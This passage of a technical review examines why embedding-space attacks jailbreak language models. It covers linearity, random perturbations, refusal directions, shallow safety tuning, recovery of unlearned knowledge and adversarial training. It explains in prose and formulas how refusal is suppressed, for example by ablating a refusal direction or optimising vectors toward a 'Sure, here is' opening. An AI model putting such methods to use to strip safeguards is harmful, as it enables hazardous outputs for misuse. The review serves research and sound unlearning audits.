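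A gradient is a noisy guide to the effect of changing a whole token, though following it sometimes leads to an excellent choice. The flat result within the top 1,024 tokens is less surprising given that all of them already had favourable gradients. The target was also an internal feature rather than a refusal, and someone who optimises embedding vectors directly can take much shorter steps.

The image experiment by Li, Li and colleagues gives some evidence about proportionality. Besides the error of the first-order approximation, they recorded the loss as they added a picture at increasing strength α:

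| Loss | α = 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.51 | 7.37 | 7.07 | 6.18 | 2.47 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.34 | – | – |
| InternVL3 | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 0.92 |

In LLaVA, a step five times as long (50 instead of 10) reduced the loss by more than 11 times as much. InternVL3's loss rose slightly up to a strength of 100, then fell by half.

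Cross-entropy can't explain a reversal like this. If the logits changed linearly with α, the cross-entropy would be convex, so it could not rise and then fall. The loss in this experiment also includes a term for the gap in probability between competing answers, which may account for some of the bending. The steps also followed an ordinary picture rather than an attacker's gradient.

### Random perturbations

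In October 2026, Dubey and colleagues found that an attacker does not need gradients. Repeated random perturbations of a request's embeddings eventually produced an unsafe answer to each of 100 harmful requests from all six models they tested. Unsafe answers were most common at intermediate perturbation sizes. Larger perturbations produced more output that was nonsense, off-topic or in another language.

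Some of this success has little to do with the perturbations. Two of the models already answered nearly every request without them. A third, Qwen2.5 1.5B, needed up to 160 perturbed runs for some requests, many more than the unperturbed model got, so repeated sampling may explain part of its result. But repeated sampling doesn't explain the result for Llama 3.1 8B. With 20 runs per request in both conditions, it answered 8 of 100 requests without perturbations and all 100 with them.

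This looks like a problem for the prediction that gradient directions far outperform random ones. That prediction compares perturbations of the same size, however, and Dubey and colleagues used large ones. Depending on the model, the perturbations were between 6% and 240% as long as the prompt's embeddings. (These figures count the padding that fills the rest of the model's context window, so the ratio for the request alone may differ.)

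In a linear model, an aligned perturbation has √*n* times the effect of a typical random one of the same norm, or about 286 times for a request of 20 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each. A random perturbation with the same norm as the prompt would therefore do about as much as an aligned one with 0.35% of that norm. Keeping the best of 20 random perturbations would improve on a typical one by a factor of about 1.9. If the linear account is correct, large random perturbations can still work, but much smaller aligned ones should work too. Dubey and colleagues didn't try gradient-based perturbations of the same size, so their study doesn't test this prediction.

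Linearity also implies that reversing a perturbation reverses its effect, so random perturbations should strengthen a refusal as often as they weaken it. If a linear model has only one possible refusal and one possible answer, and the refusal is more likely without a perturbation, fewer than half of random perturbations should produce the answer. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B took 1.8 tries on average to give its first unsafe answer and Phi-4-mini took 1.71, which implies success rates of at least 56% and 58% per try. This is only modest evidence against a linear response, because the number of requests was small and the limit of one half is approximate for a real model, which has many possible openings.

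The peak in unsafe answers at an intermediate perturbation size is weaker evidence against the linear account than it seems, because it could occur even if every logit were perfectly linear. Under that account, a larger random perturbation has a larger effect on every token's logit. Once these effects are large enough, irrelevant tokens get the highest logits and the answer becomes incoherent.

It is harder to explain why refusals break before the ability to answer does. Linearity alone gives no reason to expect random noise to favour harmful answers over refusals. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that safety tuning can also fail under noise in the activations or weights, and under quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) reports that small shifts in hidden activations can bring back unsafe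 responses. The explanation may therefore lie in what safety tuning does to a model rather than in the geometry of neural networks in general.

### Control by number of dimensions

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) argues for a rival explanation, that models are easy to attack because the attacker controls a space with more dimensions than the output. Inputs that lead to different outputs therefore tend to lie near each other. This explanation doesn't involve safety tuning.

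Fort tested this by trying to dictate a model's exact words. He took a random sequence of tokens, perturbed the embeddings of the first *a* of them, and optimised the perturbation until the model continued with a random target of *t* tokens. The longest target that succeeded half the time, *t*ₘₐₓ, grew in proportion to the number of tokens under attack:

*t*ₘₐₓ = κ*a*

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate with one input vector. Fort derives it by counting bits. A vector of *d* numbers with *p* bits each gives the attacker *dp* bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size *V* takes log₂ *V* bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of input to control one bit of output, then

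κ = *dp* / (χ log₂ *V*)

For *d* = 512, *p* = 16, *V* = 50,000 and χ = 20, the attacker has 8,192 bits and needs 20 × 15.6 = 312 of them to control each output token, so the attacker can control about 26 tokens with one vector. Fort measured 24.2 in Pythia 70M, which has nearly these dimensions.

| Model | *d* | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
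| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories 33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Fort gives the range of χ as about 16 to 25. The Pythia models fit this range, but the other three models are above it. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of parameters, embedding size and vocabulary, yet an attacker can dictate almost twice as many tokens in one as in the other. Something other than the number of dimensions must explain this difference, most likely training.

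The formula does well in other tests. When Fort let the attacker change only a fraction *f* of the coordinates, or required one perturbation to work on *n* different texts, the maximum target length followed κ*fa*/*n*. The formula also roughly predicts how much weaker text attacks are. In Pythia 70M, an attacker who could only replace tokens needed to replace about eight to control one output token, and the ratio in strength between embedding attacks and text attacks was within a factor of three of the prediction.

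A jailbreak target like "Sure, here is a guide" is only a few tokens long, and the formula suggests that an attacker can control far more than that. Llama 2 7B has vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so if χ is 20, an attacker could control about 219 output tokens by changing a single vector. Even with Phi-1's χ of 49, the attacker could control 89.

Near-linearity helps explain why a single appended vector can be enough, but not why one sometimes fails. In the 2024 preprint, a single vector often failed against Llama 2 at the first attempt, and 20 vectors worked better. If control were the only constraint, one vector should have been enough. Vicuna, which has the same embedding size and vocabulary as Llama 2, was much easier to jailbreak.

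Fort also set no limit on the size of his perturbations, and he optimised each one for up to 300 steps. His results therefore show how much an attacker can control, but not how small the perturbation can be or how far a gradient remains accurate. They are still consistent with the linear account. In an exactly linear model, each extra target token would add conditions that the attacker's coordinates must satisfy, so the longest possible target would also grow with the number of coordinates.

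### Safety tuning at the start of the answer

In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued that safety tuning often changes little beyond the first few tokens of a model's answer. They compared tuned models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers and found that the predictions differed mainly at those tokens. A tuned model is much less likely to begin a harmful answer, but once it has begun one, it continues much as the pretrained model would.

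Suppose a target opening has five tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.001 and each of the others a probability of 0.9, given the tokens before it. The first token then contributes 6.91 to the loss, and the other four contribute 0.42 in total. Because the first token accounts for about 94% of the loss, an attacker following the gradient puts nearly all their effort into making that token more likely.

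Unlike the linear account, this explains why a target without any harmful information is enough and why prefilling works so well. It may also explain the results with random perturbations. If refusing depends on one early choice while answering draws on everything learned in pretraining, noise could easily disrupt refusal without destroying the ability to answer. Easley and Farquhar describe their attack in these terms, and they target the first 16 tokens of a harmful response because models are most likely to refuse there.

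They also suggest that safety tuning may be shallow in a different sense, because it does little to change how the model represents a request. In an informal check, they applied a standard kind of refusal training and found that the model's internal representations of harmful requests barely changed. The training seemed instead to redirect the model just before it acted.

However, a response that begins by agreeing isn't always harmful. Some of the responses that the keyword test misclassified agreed to the request and then described something harmless. Evidently, either safety tuning in these models affected more than the first few words, or the attack damaged the answer.

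### Directions that control refusal

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed that a universal trigger, a piece of adversarial text that works when appended to many different inputs, succeeds because it behaves like a vector in the region of activation space that represents the attacker's target text. They found that in GPT-2, the last-layer representation of a trigger for offensive text was closer to those of offensive sentences than to those of sentences on other subjects.

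The evidence for this explanation is weak. A trigger that makes a model write offensive text tends to have a last-layer representation similar to offensive text, regardless of why it works. Triggers against vaccination and for a flat Earth were also close to sentences arguing the opposite, and didn't reliably produce the intended opinion. GPT-2 has no safety tuning, so Subhash and colleagues could not observe how an attack stops a model from refusing.

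Andy Arditi and colleagues studied refusals directly in 2024. In 13 open-weight chat models, they took the average activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a refusal direction, and its strength in the model's activations largely governs whether the model refuses. If *r* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is an activation, the following operation removes it:

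*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*)*r*

For example, if the refusal direction is *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation is *h* = (5, 0), the refusal component *r* · *h* is 3. Subtracting 3*r* from *h* leaves (3.2, −2.4), the part of *h* perpendicular to *r*. When Arditi and colleagues did this throughout a model, it stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the refusal direction made it refuse harmless requests. They also found that adversarial text can work by suppressing the same direction.

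Later, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions can control refusal, some of them independently, and that cones of directions have a similar effect. In the October 2026 comparison, removing a direction found with their method worked better on average than appending vectors.

Work on activation steering shows that refusal directions are easy to disturb by accident. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering towards ordinary behaviours could raise the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%. They attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and refusal directions. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that removing one direction from a steering vector restored much of the model's safety while largely preserving the intended effect.

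Overlap alone can't easily explain why random perturbations work. A random vector typically has only a small component along any given direction, and it's as likely to increase the activation along that direction as to reduce it. The perturbations may instead interfere with how earlier layers detect harmful requests, so that activation along the refusal direction never becomes strong. That would be a nonlinear effect, and Dubey and colleagues did not measure activations to check for it.

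### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are about different aspects of an attack, so several can be true at once. Fort's formula is about how much output an attacker can control. Shallow safety tuning and refusal directions are about how little of the model's behaviour the attacker has to change. Local linearity is about how the attacker finds a change to the embeddings that works, and how small that change can be.

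A refusal direction even gives the linear account a definite target. Let *J* be the Jacobian from the input embeddings to the activation where the direction matters. To first order, an input perturbation δ changes the refusal component by

*r* · (*J*δ) = (*J*ᵀ*r*) · δ

The most effective perturbation of a given length therefore points opposite to *J*ᵀ*r*. If the model is nearly linear between the input and that layer, one gradient is enough to find this direction, even if the later layers are highly nonlinear.

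Shallow tuning is just as compatible with the near-linearity explanation. In the five-token example, the attacker must close a gap of about 7 between the affirmative token's logit and those of its competitors. In the earlier linear model with 4,096 coordinates, changing each coordinate by 0.002 shifted a logit difference by 4.1. Many small changes could therefore close a gap of 7, and because of shallow tuning, closing it at the first token might be enough.

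Vicuna is more vulnerable than Llama 2, and on current evidence, differences in safety tuning explain this better than linearity or dimension do. The two models have the same dimensions, and nobody has shown that Vicuna is more linear. Their most obvious difference is in training, since Llama 2 had much more extensive safety tuning. Recomputing the gradient after each short step is enough to explain the speed of the attack.

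### The missing experiment

To find out how much near-linearity contributes, researchers would need to measure the error of the first-order approximation along attacks that work. Qin and colleagues measured this error in the loss. For jailbreaks it would be better to measure it in the margin *m*, the logit of the affirmative opening token minus the logit of the refusal token. This removes the bending that comes from cross-entropy. Dividing by the actual change in the margin also avoids making the error look small just because little has happened yet. If δ is the final perturbation of a successful attack and *s* is the fraction of it applied so far, the relative error is

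|*m*(*x* + *s*δ) − *m*(*x*) − *s*δ · ∇*m*(*x*)| / |*m*(*x* + *s*δ) − *m*(*x*)|

In the two-token model from earlier, this error is 3.4% for a step of 0.01 in each coordinate and 82% for a step of 0.5. Measuring it in a language model would take, for each attack, one backward pass for the gradient and one forward pass for each value of *s*. Researchers would increase *s* from 0 to 1 and record the error at the point where the model stops refusing.

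They would also need to see how often a single gradient step works on the same requests, at several lengths up to that of δ, so that an overlong step doesn't count against linearity. Together, the two measurements would distinguish cases that success rates alone confuse:

| Error when the refusal breaks | Best single step | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Usually succeeds | Near-linearity explains the attack |
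| Large | Usually succeeds | The first gradient finds a good direction but misjudges the size of the effect |
| Small | Often fails | The margin is nearly linear, but the first gradient of the loss points elsewhere, as in the "Sure" example |
| Large | Often fails | The attack depends on new gradients in a curved landscape |

Perturbations of the same length as δ but in random directions would test the prediction about direction, and applying −δ would test whether reversing a perturbation reverses its effect. The tests should include both attacks that replace the request's embeddings and attacks that append vectors to them, because replaced embeddings may stay in the linear range while appended ones leave it. High-precision calculations would keep rounding errors from hiding the effect of small steps.

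Li, Li and colleagues came close to this experiment by recording the first-order error and the loss at the same points, but their models weren't refusing anything. Measuring this error in Ciosek and colleagues' comparison, for both a safety-tuned model and its pretrained version, would also show whether safety tuning changes how linear a model is or only the size of the margin an attacker has to overcome.

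## Do embedding-space attacks recover knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove?

A successful jailbreak shows only that a model will answer a request, but testing unlearning means finding out whether the model still contains the answer. If a developer has removed a fact from the weights, an input vector can bring it back only if the attacker has put the fact into the vector. Schwinn and colleagues (2024) concluded that embedding-space attacks expose knowledge that unlearning left behind. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) replied that such attacks can make a model produce almost any text, including facts it never learned.

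### How unlearning works

Retraining a large model from scratch without the unwanted text costs too much, so developers adjust the existing weights instead. They use a forget set (text whose content the model should lose) and a retain set (text the model should handle as before). *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) sorts current methods into four groups: gradient ascent, preference optimisation, representation editing and distribution shaping.

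Gradient difference minimises

−*L*(forget) + α · *L*(retain)

where α sets how much the retain set counts. Setting α to zero gives gradient ascent. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the first term can keep falling for as long as training continues. If the answer is a single token with probability *p*, the gradient with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − *p*. This is 0.1 when the model is 90% sure of the answer and 0.99 when the probability has dropped to 1%. Training therefore pushes hardest when the answer is already unlikely, and it can ruin the model's other abilities.

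Preference-based methods treat the unwanted answer as a rejected response. The best known, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises

−(2/β) · log σ(−β log *r*)

Here *r* is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). With β = 1, this factor falls from 1 at the start to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Even so, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that NPO alone quickly wrecked their models, and they added a retain term.

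Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. For text from the forget set, it trains some of the lower layers to output a fixed random vector *c***u**. For text from the retain set, it keeps their output close to the original. If *M* is the activation at a token and *M*₀ is the original model's activation there, RMU minimises the average of

‖*M* − *c***u**‖² on the forget set, plus α‖*M* − *M*₀‖² on the retain set

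After this training, a model tends to write gibberish when a hazardous topic comes up.

Distribution-shaping methods train the model on altered output probabilities. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich used a similar method to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter. They estimated what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict, and trained Llama 2 on those predictions.

### Hiding a fact and removing it

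A model can stop giving an answer after any of this unlearning training and still contain the fact. Suppose a model's middle layers retrieve the name of Harry Potter's godfather, Sirius Black, and its later layers turn it into words. Training that changes only the later layers can lower the probability of the right answer as much as training that erases the name.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949, a model that had fully unlearned the date should still end up with the same weights, apart from randomness in training. Let *Y* be the true answer, θ the weights before unlearning and *U* the unlearning method. Removal then requires

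*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the answer. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Gradient difference may fall well short of this. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, refusal training with gradient difference left representations of harmful requests almost unchanged.

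### The Harry Potter questions

Schwinn and colleagues tested Eldan and Russinovich's model on 55 questions written by GPT-4, each with a short answer. Their attack optimised appended vectors to elicit an affirmative opening that did not contain the answer. They ran 100 iterations, read the model's response after each one, and counted a question as answered if any response contained the right keyword. In a second version, they also decoded text from the model's intermediate layers, which gave the attack more chances to produce the keyword.

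| Harry Potter questions answered | % |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, one answer each | 34.5 |
| Unlearned model, no attack | 3.6 |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples | 27.8 |
| Best attack, last layer only | 25.5 |
| Best attack, all layers | 30.9 |
| Attack and random sampling combined | 38.2 |

Without an attack, the unlearned model usually gave a made-up answer. When asked for the village near Hogwarts, it described a series of novels about a boy called Harry Snow. Under attack, it gave the correct answer, Hogsmeade.

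The best attack came close to the original model's score, but the original model had only one try at each question. With 100 tries, the original would probably have scored higher than 34.5%. Random sampling did nearly as well as the attack, although its score comes from the best of five temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). Comparing single responses is fairer. When the attack triggered the target opening, 9.7% of responses were correct, compared with 3.6% of random samples.

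The strongest evidence comes from questions that weren't used to optimise the attack. Schwinn and colleagues optimised a single vector on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it recovered 12 of the 42 answers (28.6%). These answers could not have come from the vector, because it was optimised on other questions and on response openings that contained no answers.

### The fictitious authors

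TOFU contains questions about 200 invented authors, so a model can learn the answers only from the benchmark. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on TOFU and then made it unlearn 1% of the data. They scored the responses with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a response shares with the correct answer. Without an attack, the score was 0.28 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 0.26 after unlearning by gradient difference. With the target "Sure, the answer is", the attack raised the score to between 0.49 and 0.54. Attacks optimised on a quarter of the questions scored up to 0.52 on the others.

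These scores are harder to interpret than the Harry Potter results. Two sentences about an author's birthplace can share half their words but name different cities. An attack that makes the model answer in a full sentence, repeating words from the question, could therefore raise the score without recovering any facts. Schwinn and colleagues could have checked for this by attacking a copy of Llama 2 that was not trained on TOFU, but they didn't report such a test.

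Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a further problem with TOFU in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates the benchmark, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on other questions rose significantly, although the authors are unrelated. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess, so success on held-out TOFU questions is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than success on held-out questions about Harry Potter.

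### Answers from a model that never knew them

Chen and colleagues did attack a model that had never seen TOFU. For each question, they measured how many appended vectors, or soft tokens, they needed to make a model produce the benchmark's answer. They started with one and doubled the number, up to 16, whenever 3,000 iterations weren't enough. They tested seven unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO:

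| Average number of soft tokens needed | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

No difference between the models was statistically significant. The measure is coarse, and the standard deviations were about as large as the averages, so it could easily miss a small difference. But models that had not been trained on the answers produced them about as readily as models that had, so producing an answer under this attack is not evidence that the model had learned it.

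Chen and colleagues then tried strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. One soft token produced 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400. They chose each character from 94 possibilities, so 150 characters hold about 980 bits of information. One Llama 2 vector at 16 bits per number has room for 65,536 bits, and Fort's scaling law also implies that one vector can determine a long output. Chen and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, which trains a model for a task by adjusting only some added input vectors; in the attack, the task is to produce a single piece of text.

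### Eliciting an answer or supplying it

The two attacks differ in their target. Chen and colleagues maximise the probability of the complete answer, which they acknowledge an attacker needs to know. The same procedure would presumably have produced a false birthplace if they had put one in the target, so its output is little evidence of what information the model retained.

Schwinn and colleagues used the same opening for every TOFU question, so the answer couldn't enter through the target. Their attack computes its vectors from the weights, the questions and the openings. If the questions and openings don't depend on *Y*, it follows that

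*I*(response; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*)

An attacked model's response can't contain more information about the answer than its weights do, so if the model is right more often than chance, unlearning hasn't removed the fact.

The answer can still affect the result through scoring. Someone who checks 100 responses against the right answer and counts any match is using knowledge that a real attacker may not have. If a model guesses at random among *n* equally plausible answers, at least one of *m* guesses is right with probability

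1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ᵐ

The chance that at least one of 100 independent random guesses is correct is 63% if there are 100 equally plausible answers and 9.5% if there are 1,000. Blind guessing is very unlikely to produce "Hogsmeade", but it could produce a plausible year of birth.

Chen and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to attacks that optimise towards the answer itself. It doesn't refute the Harry Potter result, but it does show which control the TOFU experiment needed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes an embedding attack that optimises towards the correct response, then reports that soft token attacks are too powerful for auditing, without limiting the claim to attacks with that target.

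| Control | Schwinn and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target leaves out the answer | Yes | No |
| Attack on a model never trained on the facts | No | Yes, for TOFU |
| Attack on the model before unlearning | No | Yes, for TOFU |
| Questions not used in the optimisation | Yes | No |
| Repeated sampling without an attack | Yes, for Harry Potter | No |

Neither group could run every control on the Harry Potter questions, because a model that was never trained on text about Harry Potter would be hard to find. Chen and colleagues noticed, however, that the unlearned model output all the supposedly forgotten information when they used a chat format and rephrased their prompts by hand. The knowledge was evidently still in the model, and extracting it didn't require an embedding-space attack.

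### Can a text prompt supply the answers too?

Feng and colleagues raised the same worry about text attacks. Łucki and colleagues had optimised a 100-token prefix that increased an unlearned model's accuracy to about 54% on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Feng and colleagues calculated that storing that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, and that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500, so the prefix itself might contain the answers.

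The prefix has room for the answers but may not contain them. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on only six questions, so it couldn't have picked up the answers to the others directly. Feng and colleagues tried to show that a prefix could still pick up such answers. They trained a small Llama model on the whole test until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on that model using seven questions. When they gave the prefix to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The experiment doesn't show whether the prefix carried over some answers from the overfitted model or just made the original model better at multiple-choice questions.

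Their evidence on answer formats is more damaging. The prefix gave 53.9% accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. Łucki and colleagues had similarly found that their prefixes could get an RMU model to discuss the test questions, but the model was often wrong and overconfident.

### Recovery from data without the answers

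Retraining can test for hidden knowledge without giving away the answers, provided the training examples don't contain them. Łucki and colleagues tried this on Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. Random guessing gives 25%. For comparison, they also trained a version to refuse the questions, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common safety-tuning method:

| WMDP-Bio accuracy, % | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
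|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning or refusal training | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| With the optimised text prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| After retraining on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Ten examples of ordinary biology can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions about hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning. RMU hid it no better than refusal training did. NPO resisted recovery best, but it also did more damage to the model's general knowledge.

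These ten examples came from the same field as the hazardous knowledge, although Łucki and colleagues describe them as unrelated to it. It is still unclear how closely related the retraining data must be. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of related examples fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while text from Wikipedia did not. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark whose retraining data leave out the answers, reports that all its benign data had some effect and that data closer to the forget set worked better. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) removed even the target word from the retraining data. A model that had forgotten Harry Potter could be made to produce Hermione's name again after learning the names of characters close to her.

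Deeb and Roger designed the cleanest of these tests. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated one, so any improvement should come from knowledge already in the weights. They defined the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, this rate was at least 88% whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers.

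The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would lower the recovery rate to about 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

To check that retraining didn't teach the answers, Deeb and Roger gave random birthdays to invented people and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays never exceeded 31.2%. They also fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then made it unlearn them. This time the recovery rate was close to chance, below 35%, for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but RMU again left most of the facts recoverable.

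Facts learned in fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. TOFU's facts are learned in fine-tuning, and gradient difference is one of the two methods Schwinn and colleagues tested on TOFU. The increase in word overlap they observed could still reflect real recovery, because they used a different model from Deeb and Roger and may have unlearned less thoroughly. But Deeb and Roger's result makes the missing control more important.

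### What a sound audit would need

An audit that relies on one kind of attack can miss knowledge that a model still has. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B's score on a simple task from 78.9 to zero. Quantization, two kinds of prompt attack and examples in the prompt did not restore the knowledge, but retraining raised the score to 78.2. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also reports significant residual knowledge in models whose unlearning looks successful by standard measures of their output.

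An audit can also reject a model that was never trained on the deleted records. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) examined a common test for distinguishing deleted records from records the model never saw. They ran it on models retrained without the deleted records, which should have had an AUC of about 0.5, meaning that the two groups look alike. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 0.122 and a Qwen model scored 0.257, so the test wrongly rejected both. Better-matched comparison records moved the Qwen score to 0.523, which suggests that a mismatch between the records caused that failure. Gulati and Wunder didn't establish a cause for the Llama score. On the only benchmark where the original test worked, none of the unlearning settings they tried passed their full audit, which also checked whether the model kept its other abilities.

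For an embedding-space attack, the same principle means attacking several models with known histories alongside the unlearned one:

| Model | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Shows how many facts the attack can bring out when they are certainly present |
| Never trained on the facts | Shows how many answers come from guessing, or from the attack itself |
| Trained to hide the facts | Shows whether the attack can find knowledge that is hidden but present |

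Deeb and Roger built a model of the third kind. They taught it birthdays by training only the earlier half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the later half. The birthdays must therefore have remained in the early layers, and retraining raised accuracy from 35% to 83%. If an embedding attack recovered nothing from such a model, the attack's failure on another model would be weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

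If *A* is the share of test questions an attacked model answers correctly, the share of knowledge recovered is

(*A*(unlearned) − *A*(never trained)) / (*A*(before unlearning) − *A*(never trained))

Suppose that, under attack, the unlearned model answers 45% of questions correctly, a model never trained on the relevant material answers 10%, and the model before unlearning answers 60%. The attack has then recovered 35 of a possible 50 percentage points, or 70%. This calculation is fair only if every model gets the same number of attempts.

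The test must also control what information the attack adds. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images and text, optimises its attack on one set of examples and tests it on another. It leaves the answers out of the attack and reports how often the model answers correctly without being attacked. Feng and colleagues also want auditors to declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. A budget in bits would rule out most embedding attacks, because a single vector can hold far more information than a 100-token prompt, so keeping the answers out of the optimisation is the better safeguard. Auditors should also have the model write its answers in full, because scores based on multiple-choice letters can overstate what it can tell anyone.

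Evidence of deletion that a company offers its users needs careful reading. Tiwary and colleagues propose that providers demonstrate deletion by showing that the unlearned model assigns much lower probabilities to the deleted data than the original did. Where this gap is too small, they train the model to widen it. Their full system then drafts responses with the original model and uses the gap to detect and reject drafts that contain forgotten content. This may satisfy a user who only sees the responses, but the system still uses the original weights, which contain everything the original model learned.

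### Does linearity help explain recovery?

Local linearity could explain how an attacker quickly finds vectors that produce the affirmative opening, but not why the right answer follows, because that depends on what the weights contain. Even a perfectly linear model would not produce the name Hogsmeade after "Sure, the answer is" if it had never learned that name.

In the Harry Potter experiment, an attack better able to reach its target could even recover fewer answers. The linear account implies that more vectors give an attacker more control. But when Schwinn and colleagues decoded only the last layer, their universal attack recovered the answers to 25.5% of questions with one vector and 16.4% with 20. They attribute the drop to overfitting.

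Łucki and colleagues' work on activations comes closest to providing evidence for linearity. They adapted the method that Arditi and colleagues used on refusals, taking the difference between the original and unlearned models' average activations at each layer and removing that direction while the model ran. Accuracy rose to 64.7% for RMU, slightly above the original model's score, but only to 45.1% for NPO. A simple linear operation can therefore undo RMU almost completely, which makes sense because RMU pushes activations towards one fixed vector. But this doesn't show that activations change linearly with the input embeddings, as an attacker who controls only the input needs them to do.

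There is reason to expect the opposite for RMU. Łucki and colleagues compare RMU to a step function because the activations become distorted as soon as the model detects a hazardous concept and stay distorted for every later token. Near a sharp step, a first-order approximation is accurate only over very short distances. Their text attack worked after they redesigned it to stop the model from detecting the concept.

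Researchers could test the linear account directly by running an attack whose target omits the answer, then measuring the logit of the correct answer's first token along the path from the original input to the final vectors. They can use the answer for this measurement as long as they don't use it to choose the vectors. If the gradient at the original input predicted the rise in that logit, near-linearity would help explain how the attack recovers the stored fact as well as how it triggers the opening.

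## Can training make a model resist embedding-space attacks?

Developers can train a model to refuse even when someone attacks it, instead of trying to remove knowledge through unlearning. In tests, this training has made text jailbreaks much rarer, usually with a small increase in wrongful refusals. It has worked far less well against attackers who choose the input vectors themselves.

### Training on attacks

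Adversarial training combines two optimisations. For an image classifier, the developer looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *T*(*x*) of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

where *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, *T*(*x*) is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the training data. The inner step finds the most damaging perturbation for the current weights. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image. Training repeats both steps many thousands of times, so the method is only practical if the inner step is cheap.

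Someone attacking a language model usually wants a particular harmful answer *ŷ*, so the inner step looks for the perturbation δ that makes *ŷ* most likely. The outer step then minimises

−log *p*(*y* | *x* + δ) + log *p*(*ŷ* | *x* + δ) − log *p*(*u* | *q*)

The first term makes a refusal *y* more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third rewards a useful answer *u* to an ordinary request *q*. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used a loss of this form for R2D2 in 2024, and found that without the third term the model might refuse everything.

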